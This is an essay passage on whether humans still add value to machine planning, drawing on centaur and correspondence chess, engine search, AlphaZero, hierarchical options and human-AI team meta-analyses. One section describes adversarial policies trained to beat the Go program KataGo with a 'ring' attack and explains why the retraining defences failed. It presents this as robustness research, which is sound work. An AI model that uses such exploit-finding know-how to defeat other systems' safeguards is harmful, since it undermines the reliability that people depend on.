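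One game shows how a person could miss a chance to help the engine. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, had a winning queen check on move 34. The engines he consulted rated it as roughly a draw because it depended on a rook sacrifice that gained an advantage only about ten moves later. He trusted them and exchanged into an even endgame. In later tests, Stockfish took three minutes to find the check. When the tester entered the next few moves by hand, it took about half a minute to find the sacrifice. Günes had taken three and a half minutes over his move, so he had time to direct the search, which is the first item on Cowen's list and might well have won him the game.

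A centaur team led by Anson Williams of England won the 2014 Freestyle Battle by a point (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*). The result doesn't clearly show better planning. Molina, one of the entrants, wrote in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (2014) that finishing near the top depended on beating the weakest players, and that blunders and missed games had influenced the results.

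By 2017 centaurs had lost almost all of their advantage over engines. Accounts conflict on whether a centaur or an engine won that year's $20,000 Ultimate Challenge. In *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias still thought centaurs played better than engines, but by so little that the choice was "more a question of style than one of strength". Thomas Zipproth, who built an opening book for engines, said in the same discussion that most wins had come from errors in such books or from playing weak opponents. He warned that, with so many draws, a mouse slip or a lost connection could affect the result more than the quality of play. The large freestyle tournaments have since stopped, so there is no similar record for today's engines.

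### Correspondence chess

If people need time to improve on an engine, correspondence chess should suit them best. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows players to use engines and typically gives them 50 days for every ten moves. A world championship final usually has 17 players, each of whom plays all the others, and lasts about two years.

Leonardo Ljubičić, a business manager from Croatia, won the 28th final, which began in 2013. His rating in ordinary chess was about 2200, far below grandmaster level, and he estimated that his engines were above 3300. He told Fischer (2016), in *Better than an engine*, that people contributed mainly by choosing the opening and by steering the engine towards or away from certain types of position. He preferred to use one engine for years so that he could learn its weaknesses, and he followed its analysis as it ran instead of leaving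 it for hours and accepting the answer.

Ljubičić's win against Zdeněk Straka is close to an ideal example of Kasparov's division. Ljubičić studied Straka's past games and chose an opening that he expected to lead to a position Straka would handle badly. On move 21 he reached the position he had been aiming for since move one. He had not analysed it fully, but he could see that White's pieces were active and Black's were cramped. On move 30 the engines tended not to recommend advancing the white king. Ljubičić noticed that their assessment of White's chances did not improve as they searched deeper, took this as a sign that White needed a different approach, and advanced the king anyway. He could not find a clear win in the ending that followed, but the engines gradually found one.

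This game also offers evidence that the division is eroding. Straka's decisive mistake was a pawn move that was sound according to the opening theory of the time. Ljubičić's plan worked because he found a gap in what players knew and engines could calculate in 2013, and such gaps close as engines improve.

#### The disappearance of wins

Figures from the American league CCLA and the ICCF show how the finals changed:

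| Final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26 per cent |
| 13th | 1989–1998 | 49 per cent |
| 18th | 2003–2005 | 68 per cent |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 75 per cent |
| 28th | 2013–2017 | 85 per cent |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93 per cent |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88 per cent |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 93 per cent |

The last two figures understate the trend. In the 32nd final, one player lost 13 of his 16 games, and only four other games had a winner. In the 33rd, all ten wins were awarded because Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion, died during the event (Tani 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The ten players who received them shared the title. The other six had drawn with Dronov, presumably before he died, so the championship probably depended on who still had a game against him in progress. By August 2026, 54 per cent of the games in the 34th final had finished,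 all of them draws (Tani 2026, in the next *Report*).

Jon Edwards, the American who won the 32nd final, still believed in human planning. He wrote in *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023) that he had inspired and directed the long-term manoeuvres in his games and used computers to check them. He thought engines were weak at long-term planning when the pawns are locked in place.

His game against Sergey Osipov in that final shows both the plan and its limits. Edwards wanted to provoke Osipov into advancing a pawn on the b-file to b3, after which White could double rooks on the g-file and break through. By move 71 the pawn had reached b5. Edwards believed he could force it further, but he would have needed more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a player to claim a draw after fifty. He tried something else, and the game was drawn on move 119. Edwards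 describes the game in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), where he also says he won only two games in the final, one of them because of a clerical error.

### What the draws can hide

The draws in correspondence chess do not prove that people now add nothing to the game, because a better position earns no extra points unless it is good enough to win. Edwards may have planned better than any engine in his game against Osipov, but he got the same half point as someone who copied every move from Stockfish.

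Suppose a player who adds nothing wins 1 per cent of games and a player with good ideas wins 2 per cent. Over a final of 16 games, the first has an 85 per cent chance of winning none and the second a 72 per cent chance. To tell the two apart reliably, we would need more than 2,000 games from each, or well over a hundred finals. No engine enters a final alone, so we also have no baseline to compare the players' results with.

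Draws can also hide the harm people do, because when several moves all keep the game level, a person can replace the engine's choice with a slightly worse one and still draw. The harm that does show up comes mostly from clerical errors. While the 33rd final was still in progress, Jouni (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, counted 55 draws, and another contributor to the discussion said he would not be surprised if the only win came from a player miscopying an engine's move.

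In November 2025, correspondence chess players began a 13-player tournament to test retired physicist Venceslav Rutar's scoring system, which rewards small advantages. A win scores 5–0, an equal draw 2–2, and a draw in which one side has more material 3–1. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, says the aim is to separate players who would otherwise tie, since about 98 per cent of games in many tournaments are now drawn. The system might also show whether some people regularly get more out of their engines than others. To show that a person with an engine does better than the engine alone, the organisers would also have to enter engines without partners.

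### Does chess tell us about other work?

Chess has fixed rules, a single agreed goal and a board that both players can see in full. A program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result. A manager deciding whether to open a factory has none of these advantages, and may disagree with colleagues about what counts as success. Machines might therefore take over planning much more slowly outside chess, and there might be some planning they can never do.

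Edwards, by contrast, calls correspondence chess a "canary in the coal mine" and expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to come under similar pressure within a decade. Cowen imagined someone who helps a program to read medical scans, adds value for thirteen years while finding it harder each year, and then suddenly adds none. These are predictions by analogy, and chess alone cannot confirm them. But the differences between chess and other work do not show that people will keep their role elsewhere either. To judge either claim, we need evidence from the other fields, such as the Air Force's planning experiments.

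Chess may also exaggerate how completely the human contribution disappears. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most strong players believe, then two nearly perfect engines will draw and no human partner can improve the result. Many other tasks have no such limit. If a freight company's software produces an excellent delivery schedule, a dispatcher who cuts fuel use by another half per cent still saves money, and that work could be well worth paying for.

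### Moving up a level

Another reply is that as machines take over one planning task after another, people will move to a higher level each time. Fighter pilots who no longer fly every manoeuvre could direct several aircraft. Ljubičić left most of the work of finding moves to engines and concentrated on openings and types of position. He said his tactics in ordinary chess got worse as a result, but his grasp of strategy improved. That is one player's impression, but it suggests someone can lose skill at a lower level and still get better at a higher one.

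Elite players cannot consult engines during a game, but they have made a similar move in their preparation. In *Šachům vládnou stroje už dávno*, the grandmaster Markoš (2026) says that chess players now hardly ever work out answers themselves. People still choose what to ask and how to use the answer. An engine may rate three openings as equally sound, and the player then picks the one likely to make a particular opponent most uncomfortable. TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules of the game* reports that younger grandmasters exploit the fact that engines assume perfect play and ignore how hard a decision is for a person. A world championship match gives players plenty of opportunity to do this, because each has months to prepare for one opponent.

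This is real strategy, and it works because the opponent is human and will make mistakes. In correspondence chess, the same kind of preparation now almost never produces wins. A program could also take over this work by studying an opponent's past games and learning which positions cause them trouble.

As machines take over planning, people can move to higher-level decisions until only the goal is left. If software sets a shop's prices, the owner can still decide what to sell. If software decides that too, the owner can choose which customers to serve. An owner who decides only what the business is for is setting a goal, not choosing a strategy. Chess has few levels of decision above the moves because its rules fix the goal. Business has more, and better machines may add new ones by making larger projects possible. But a new level gives people planning work only if they plan better than the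 machines or can improve the machines' plans.

People could run out of planning work well before they reach the goal. One system might learn to plan at several levels at once, so that a person freed from setting prices finds that the software already chooses the products. Machines might also master each new level faster than people can learn it. Higher levels also have fewer jobs. An air force needs fewer commanders than pilots, so a profession could move up successfully even as most of its members lose their planning role.

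Defenders of this reply should say in advance which decisions they expect people to keep improving, and with which machines, so that the reply can be tested. The retreat would be over in a field if people no longer improved the results even when they were free to intervene at any level below the goal.

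## Whether strategy is more than deep calculation

The erosion argument assumes that people do the planning only because machines do not yet plan well enough. It would fail if planning needed a kind of thinking that no amount of calculation can replace. Chess and Go are good places to look for such thinking, because researchers can count the positions a program examines and see what it misses.

### How an engine chooses a move

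A traditional engine starts from the current position and searches a tree of its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. At some depth it stops and scores the position at the end of each line with its evaluation function, usually in pawns. A knight might add three pawns to the score, for example, and an exposed king might subtract half a pawn.

The engine then works backwards, keeping the highest score wherever White is to move and the lowest wherever Black is to move, because Black will choose the reply that is worst for White. Shannon (1950) set out this method in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, before anyone had programmed a computer to play the game.

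The tree grows quickly. With about 35 legal moves in each position, a search of six plies ends in 1.8 billion positions. The engine can skip most of them. Suppose it has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that a second move allows a reply that wins a knight. It can drop the second move without checking the other replies, because the opponent already has one that makes it worse than the first. If the engine always examined the best moves first, this pruning would cut the 1.8 billion positions to about 86,000. Each extra ply would then multiply the work by about six on average (the square root of 35) instead of 35. Even so, a computer a thousand times faster would search only about four plies deeper.

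Anything beyond the search depth is invisible to the engine. The winners of the 2005 freestyle tournament learned to work around this horizon effect, which can decide whether a program finds a plan. In the pawn ending from the first section, White starts a pawn ahead and can offer the a-pawn as bait. Imagine a program that judges positions only by counting pawns:

| Search depth | What has happened by then | White's lead |
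|---|---|---|
| 6 plies | Black has taken the a-pawn | None |
| 7 plies | White has taken one pawn in return | One pawn |
| 9 plies | White has taken both black pawns | Two pawns |

When the program searches six plies ahead, it rejects playing the bait because the move seems to give away a pawn. At nine plies it chooses the move, even though nobody has programmed it with anything about luring kings away from the centre.

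### Strategy as a summary of calculation

One could conclude from this example that strategy is just a name for calculation too long to carry out. Chess teachers say that a pawn far from the others is valuable in this type of ending. Their rule sums up many races like this one, and a player who could count every race to the end would not need it. Chess is a finite game, so a complete search would show whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss, without any need for judgement.

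Computers have already done this for small endings. In the 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, built a database covering every position with king and queen against king and rook. Players knew that the queen should win, and their rule for the defender was to keep the king and rook close together to delay defeat. Thompson's program defended without following that rule, and several masters failed to beat it. The rule had been a summary of the best moves, but not a very accurate one. The grandmaster Walter Browne had fifty moves to win a position that perfect play wins in thirty, and had to accept a draw. After a week's study he tried again from another position and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. When people asked Thompson to explain the program's moves, he could only say that the database listed them as best.

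Endgame databases now cover positions with up to seven pieces, but the full game is far too large to treat this way. Even with ideal pruning, an engine examining 60 million positions a second would need about eight quadrillion years to search forty plies, or twenty moves by each side. Engines reach such depths only by ignoring most moves, and they need some way to select which ones to ignore. The view that strategy is a summary of deep calculation may therefore be true in principle but of little help in practice. At any depth a computer can reach, a person or program still has to judge the positions where the search stops.

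### Kramnik against Deep Fritz

Machines were still weak at that judgement in October 2002, when Vladimir Kramnik played eight games in Bahrain against Deep Fritz, an eight-processor version of the engine Fritz. Kramnik had taken the world title from Kasparov two years earlier and had practised against a copy of the program for several months. The German grandmaster Karsten Müller expected him to aim for closed positions, which computers had difficulty with (Mueller (2002)). In a closed position the pawns block one another, little happens for many moves, and a search finds few captures or threats.

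Kramnik won the second and third games in roughly this way. On move twelve of the second game, Fritz put a bishop back on its starting square. ChessBase's *Kramnik Squeezes the Machine to Win Game 2* (2002) explains that in Fritz's calculations Kramnik would retreat a knight, after which both sides would repeat moves and draw. Kramnik had no reason to retreat, so the bishop move wasted time. Later in the same game, Fritz found a series of tactical blows that Kramnik had never imagined, and he had to think for a long time before he found an answer.

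The third game shows how much further ahead strategic judgment can reach than calculation. Kramnik exchanged queens and reached a position with fixed pawns, where Fritz had no useful plan. He said afterwards that he knew he was winning when Fritz weakened its pawns on move nineteen (ChessBase's *Kramnik Fights Back to Win Game 3, Leads 2.5-0.5*, 2002). The win took thirty more moves, or about sixty plies. Fritz could evaluate 3.5 million moves a second (Dawn's *Kramnik trounces Deep Fritz*, 2002), which is enough for about ten plies with three minutes to think and ideal pruning. Kramnik judged that the weak pawns would eventually fall and worked out the details as he went along, without calculating all sixty plies in advance.

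Kramnik led Fritz 3–1 at the halfway point, but the match finished 4–4. During two rest days, Fritz's programmers changed its openings so that the queens stayed on the board. Kramnik blundered in the fifth game. In the sixth he sacrificed a knight for an attack, met nearly perfect defence, and resigned in a position that later analysis showed he could have held (ChessBase). His long-range judgement therefore helped him a good deal in the right kind of position, but it did not make him the stronger player overall. The machine's recovery also depended on human strategy, since people decided which positions it should aim for.

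Programmers then tried to narrow the gap. Thompson used to joke that no amount of chess knowledge could make up for losing one ply of search. But when ChessBase taught its program Fritz which squares are good for the pieces, Fritz did not become measurably weaker than its rivals, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005). Before the change, Fritz might rate several quiet moves as almost equal and pick an odd-looking one because it scored "a millionth of a pawn better". By 2005 it searched about sixteen plies, and grandmasters found its play more human.

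### The case for a different kind of judgement

The rival view is that strategy needs a kind of judgement that faster calculation will not produce. John Arquilla, a professor at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argued this in *What Deep Blue Taught Kasparov*, published in The Christian Science Monitor after Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997. He argued that Kasparov had been the better strategist, and had lost because he resigned a game he could have saved and missed wins in others. Arquilla wanted research money to go to the qualitative side of computing instead of raw speed. But he also called Deep Blue's play in the second game a strategic masterpiece and credited it to new skills its programmers had given it, which implies that a machine could acquire the judgement he thought was missing.

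The best argument that strategy is more than deep calculation is how little people calculate. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) estimate in *AlphaZero* that a grandmaster searches hundreds of moves per decision and a leading traditional engine tens of millions. If Kramnik had played the way Fritz did, only more slowly, he would have had no chance against it in Bahrain. He must have been doing something else well, but this doesn't show that only people can do it.

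#### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, was a test of whether a machine could learn such judgement. Instead of an evaluation function written by people, it uses a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. For a given position, the network assigns each move a probability and estimates the final result. A search then looks further along the moves that seem promising.

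The network started with only the rules and played at random. It improved by playing against itself and adjusting its numbers to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the results of the games. Training for chess took about nine hours, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the games.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full results for AlphaZero in December 2018, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. In 1,000 games against the 2016 version of Stockfish that had won the main computer championship, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It searched 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish searched 60 million. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it examined about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did.

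These figures show that AlphaZero did not win by looking at more positions, but they do not mean that it did a thousandth of the computing. Running a position through a large neural network takes far more arithmetic than applying a traditional evaluation function, and the two programs used different hardware. Search still mattered, since Stockfish came out ahead when it had thirty times as much time (*AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*).

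AlphaZero's games also looked strategic. In several of them it gave up pieces for advantages that helped it only much later. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who studied thousands of its games, said that traditional engines "can drift" when a position has no solution they can calculate, and that AlphaZero was at its best in those positions. Kramnik had exploited this tendency to drift in 2002. In *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, Kasparov called the program's approach "human-like" and compared it to what Shannon had called Type B, a method that examines only the promising lines.

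AlphaZero is evidence against the strongest form of both views. Strategic judgement differs from searching deeper during a game, as Arquilla thought, since AlphaZero had more of it and won with far less searching. But it isn't exclusively human or independent of calculation, because AlphaZero's judgement came from searches and results in millions of earlier games. It could be described as calculation done in advance and stored in a compressed form. A grandmaster's intuition, built up from years of play and study, may be similar, although AlphaZero's results can't establish that.

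In August 2020, Stockfish began using a small neural network to evaluate positions and kept its fast search. Most leading engines now combine learned judgement with deep calculation, so a person who wants to supply the judgement can no longer assume the engine lacks it.

### Teaching a program's plans to grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence that AlphaZero has something like strategic ideas, against the sceptical view that "judgement" is only a flattering word for its numbers. The researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

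The researchers defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task, and they looked for concepts that lead to plans. Their method had four steps:

1. They took positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each one they compared the line of play that the program preferred with lines it had considered and rejected.
2. They looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger throughout the preferred line than in the rejected ones (or weaker, if the plan was to avoid something). They favoured patterns that involved as few parts of the network as possible.
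3. They tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet know it. This step eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
4. They kept only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than they fitted games between people, which removed another 27 per cent of those that remained.

The remaining concepts became the basis for chess puzzles. Each grandmaster first tried a set without help, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same positions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

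| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 2 | 33 per cent | 58 per cent |
| 3 | 25 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 4 | 38 per cent | 44 per cent |

One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one of its puzzles, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away, and then retreated. The bishop's first move provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and in one line this justified giving up White's queen many moves before the benefit appeared. A grandmaster had suggested moving the bishop directly to its final square, which seems to save a move. The grandmaster found none of the four plans for this concept before studying it, and two out of four afterwards.

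Another concept, about preferring space to material, did not carry over. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but then missed the idea in a new position. In other cases, players mentioned the right move in their notes but chose a more familiar one.

The gains are encouraging, but the samples are small. Judging by the percentages, each player attempted 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the fourth grandmaster's improvement was one extra puzzle. The four players' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If the lessons had no effect and both sets of puzzles were equally hard, a rise that large would happen about 2 per cent of the time. But the researchers could not guarantee that the sets were equally hard, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's analysis. A better test would give half the players the two sets in reverse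 order, and give half ordinary coaching.

If the result holds up, it counts against the idea that a machine's strength is all calculation. The grandmasters could not have learned to search 60,000 positions a second, but they seem to have learned which features of a position are worth planning around. They learned strategy from a machine, whereas in Kasparov's account of the 2005 tournament, people coached the machines to look more deeply into positions.

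### Levels of planning in mathematics

Even if machines can judge positions, strategy might still need a separate ability to organise many small actions into a few large ones. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh (1999) gave a mathematical account of how a program could do this in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. They called the larger units options. An option has three parts:

- a set of situations in which it can start
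- a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions while it runs
- a stopping condition, which gives the chance of ending in each situation

In the pawn ending, "win Black's pawns with the king" could be an option. It can start once Black's king has gone after the bait, and it stops when both pawns are gone or Black's king gets back in time. Its policy determines White's king moves in between. A single move also counts as an option, which always stops after one step.

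A program can compare long and short options on the same scale. The value of an option is the expected reward while it runs plus the value of the situation in which it ends (rewards further in the future may count for less). Suppose a robot loses one point for each step. An option that takes six steps to a doorway, from which the goal is four steps away, has a value of minus ten. The robot can compare this with the value of taking one step in another direction.

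The researchers tried this in a simulated building with four rooms. The program's estimates of how to reach the goal spread outwards one square at a time when it used single steps, and a whole room at a time when it used options for walking to each doorway. The researchers also proved that a program that knows the true values never does worse on average by abandoning an option whenever a fresh choice would be worth more. Formula 1 strategists do much the same when they drop a one-stop plan because of a safety car.

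Options can use other options, so more levels can be added on top as long as they are useful. The framework does not assign the top level to a person. The rule for choosing among options is another policy, and a program can learn it by the same methods it uses to learn single moves. A person could just as well work at the bottom, carrying out steps that a program selects.

In 1999, though, the researchers did contribute something strategic by choosing the doorways as intermediate aims, and the program only had to decide which to head for. Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Precup removed much of that help in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2017), where a program learned the options and people specified only how many there should be. Someone who wants to reserve the top level for people therefore needs a reason other than its being the top, although these results don't prove that machines make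 good plans at every level.

### A plan that beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, a program found the plan and a person carried it out. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Its training used less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

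The first successful trick was to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo did little or no searching. After the researchers blocked it and repeated the training, the adversary found a more serious trick. The adversary let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo did not protect the ring in time and lost a large part of its position at once.

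Even amateurs could beat the adversary at Go, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo was playing well above the level of the best humans. The adversary still won 72 per cent when KataGo searched ten million positions for every move.

That last figure is evidence against the idea that deeper search turns every strategic problem into a tactical one. More calculation did help, but very slowly. A selective search mostly examines lines that the network rates as important. If the network wrongly rates the ring as safe, the search can examine millions of positions and still neglect the ones that matter.

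People could understand the plan by studying the adversary's games. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it in 2023 to beat KataGo without a computer's help. This reversed Kasparov's division, since the plan came from a computer and a person chose the individual moves. KataGo calculated far better than Pelrine could, but he won because the plan exploited something it evaluated incorrectly.

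#### Attempts to repair the weakness

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had been using the first since December 2022, adding positions with rings to the program's training. The improved program never lost to the original adversary, but after some further training the adversary won 92 per cent of its games with a slight variation on the same attack. That further training took only 8 per cent as much computing as the defence. A version of KataGo from May 2024 lost 56 per cent of its games to another ring attack, even when it searched more than 65,000 positions a move.

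In the second defence, the researchers spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final program rarely lost to the attacks it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained separately with less than 5 per cent as much computing, beat it in 81 per cent of games at a moderate search setting. This attack became less effective when KataGo searched more.

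For the third, they used a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case the original design caused the weakness. The new program played at a professional level and was also vulnerable to ring attacks.

By 2024 the defences had stopped the known attacks and made some new ones less reliable, but they had not removed the underlying weakness. People see the variations on the ring as much the same, and a novice can learn to defend against them from a short explanation, but the programs seemed to learn them one at a time. This is better evidence that strategy differs in kind from calculation than anything in the chess results, because millions of games and very deep searches had not given the programs an idea that amateurs pick up easily.

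The fault may still lie in how people train these programs and not in a limit on what machines can learn. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing against a copy of itself does little to make a program explore unusual positions, since both sides have the same weakness. The human advantage is also limited to recognising one type of danger, and a person who can do that would still lose to KataGo in an ordinary game.

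## Whether a human planner improves a stronger machine

An amateur Go player who has learned about ring attacks can spot a danger that KataGo overlooks. If that player could replace any of KataGo's moves, the team could be stronger than the program alone, as long as the player stepped in only when a ring was forming. A player who also tried to improve KataGo's openings would probably make the team weaker.

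### The arithmetic of overrides

An override replaces the machine's choice with the person's. It adds a success if the machine was wrong and the person is right, and removes one if the machine was right and the person is wrong. Any other override leaves the score unchanged. The team's successes therefore equal those the machine would have had alone, plus those that overrides add, minus those they remove.

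Suppose a machine is right in 95 of 100 cases and a person overrides it in 10. Two of the overrides correct a mistake, five replace a correct choice with a wrong one, and three make no difference. The person may well remember the two corrections, but the team is right in 92 cases, three fewer than the machine alone.

A planner who is weaker than the machine can still help by recognizing when the machine is wrong. Someone who would get only 60 of the 100 cases right alone could raise the team's score from 95 to 98 by overriding the machine three times, as long as each override replaced a wrong answer with a right one.

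This gets harder as the machine improves. On a yes-or-no question every override changes the result, so overriding pays only in cases where the machine is wrong more than half the time. Imagine a person who overrides 80 per cent of a machine's mistakes on such questions, and also 5 per cent of its correct answers:

| Machine alone, out of 100 | Mistakes rescued | Correct answers spoiled | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
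| 80 | 16 | 4 | 92 |
| 95 | 4 | 4.75 | 94.25 |
| 99 | 0.8 | 4.95 | 94.85 |

The person spots mistakes equally well in every row, but starts to do harm once the machine is right about 94 per cent of the time, because there are fewer mistakes left to find and more correct answers to spoil. To keep helping the machine in the last row, the person would have to cut false alarms from 5 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

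### What experiments on teams have found

To test for complementarity, researchers need to score the person, the machine and the team separately. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, points out that when people play better with a computer's help, this shows only that the computer improves their play.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered 106 experiments that reported all three scores. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and yielded 370 comparisons. To put the comparisons on one scale, the researchers divided each difference in average performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. On this scale, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

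Teams did better than people alone by 0.64. Against the better of the two partners, they did worse:

| Experiments | Team compared with its better member |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| Person stronger than machine | +0.46 |
| Machine stronger than person | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task is probably real.

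The last row is the most relevant to human planners. On average, adding a weaker person to a stronger machine made the results worse. In more than 95 per cent of the teams, the person saw the machine's output and then made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, and they illustrate this with one earlier study that used the same set-up for different tasks:

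| Task | Program alone | Person alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73 per cent | 55 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73 per cent | 81 per cent | 90 per cent |

With the hotel reviews, people wrongly overruled the program more often than they corrected it, by four answers per hundred. With the birds, they must have corrected at least 17 of the program's 27 mistakes. The program was equally accurate at both tasks, so the difference came from the people or from how easy the program's mistakes were to see. A person who knows birds can see that the beak doesn't match the species the program named. People judging the reviews did little better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding when to overrule the program.

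Labelling a photograph involves no planning, however, and about 85 per cent of the comparisons came from tasks where people chose from fixed options. Writing a plan is more like the creative tasks, because a person can keep the good parts of a machine's draft and change the rest. Only three experiments gave the person and the machine separate parts of the job in advance, as Kasparov's division does. Those teams beat their better member by 0.22 on average, but with only four comparisons, the gain could easily be luck. The overall loss is therefore good evidence against giving a weaker person the final say over a machine's answers, but much weaker evidence against having a person plan and a machine execute.

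Most of the experiments also treated all mistakes as equally bad. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in radiology or bail decisions a rare error can be extremely harmful, so it may be worth including people who prevent such errors even if they lower average accuracy. In the example of the 95-per-cent machine, correcting two errors that would each have caused a death would easily justify introducing five that each caused a short delay.

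#### Newer machines

There was some reason to hope that the loss would shrink. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found neither an overall gain nor an overall loss in studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

The latest figures are less encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI. By late October they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Human-AI teams outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, teams fell short of their better member by 0.35. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

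AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second agent, using a different company's model, rechecked the numbers from another 30 and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. A more serious limitation is that the analysis includes only peer-reviewed studies, so many of the machines in it are probably older and a good deal weaker than those people use today. If people override today's machines as often as they did the older ones, the arithmetic above suggests that they now lose more by doing so.

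One finding does favour a division of labour. Teams did better relative to their better member when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without adjusting for the number of tests, so a few would look important by chance. Researchers may also divide up the tasks that are easiest to divide. We also can't tell from this result whether it helps to give the person the planning part.

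An average over such varied experiments may not describe any particular team well. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 papers into five quite different kinds of team and questioned whether findings carry over between them.

People may also get better at overriding the machine with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the data behind the 2024 results and suggests that teams benefit when people both receive explanations from the AI and find out whether each decision was right. People who never learn which of their overrides helped can't improve. The winners of the 2005 freestyle tournament got this kind of feedback from thousands of engine games, but a manager who overrules a five-year forecast may have to wait five years to find out whether that was right.

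### How hard useful overrides are to find

A weaker partner may have good ideas that nobody can tell from its bad ones. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) separated the question of whether the partner has good ideas from the question of whether they can be identified, using chess teams made entirely of programs. One member was a version of Maia that imitates human players rated about 1900. The other was Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Neither searched ahead. The team played any move they agreed on, and a "manager" chose between their moves when they disagreed.

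The first team paired Maia with a Leela of similar strength. Each version of the team played 1,000 games against Stockfish:

| Player or manager | Share of points |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35 per cent |
| Maia alone | 40 per cent |
| Team managed by a strong engine | up to 50 per cent |
| Team managed by a program trained on game results | 54 per cent |
| Team managed by an "oracle" | 80 per cent |

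The trained manager was given only the position, not the two suggested moves, and learned which partner tended to do better from there. It still outdid the strong engine, which would have scored 94 per cent if it had played its own moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that the engine did worse because it judged each move as though it would play the rest of the game itself, when Maia and Leela had to play on and could not always follow up correctly.

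Unlike any human partner, the oracle could play out both moves against a copy of the opponent and pick the one that turned out better. Some of its 80 per cent comes from that foresight and may have little to do with Maia's human style. A second copy of Leela that played slightly differently might have given the oracle nearly as many useful alternatives.

The researchers then paired the same Maia with three progressively stronger versions of Leela. Both managers still improved on Leela alone with the first version, but neither did with the two strongest. The oracle still made large gains by choosing Maia's move only occasionally. Maia's good suggestions were still valuable, but they had become too rare for the other managers to pick out. If people resemble Maia in this respect, they will stop being able to improve a machine well before they run out of useful ideas.

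#### Is strategy where the human advantage lies?

If people were better at strategy, a team could follow the person in strategic positions and the machine in tactical ones. Evidence once supported this rule. In 1982 Danny Kopec and Ivan Bratko reported that machines excelled at tactical chess problems and people at positional ones, especially those about pawn structure.

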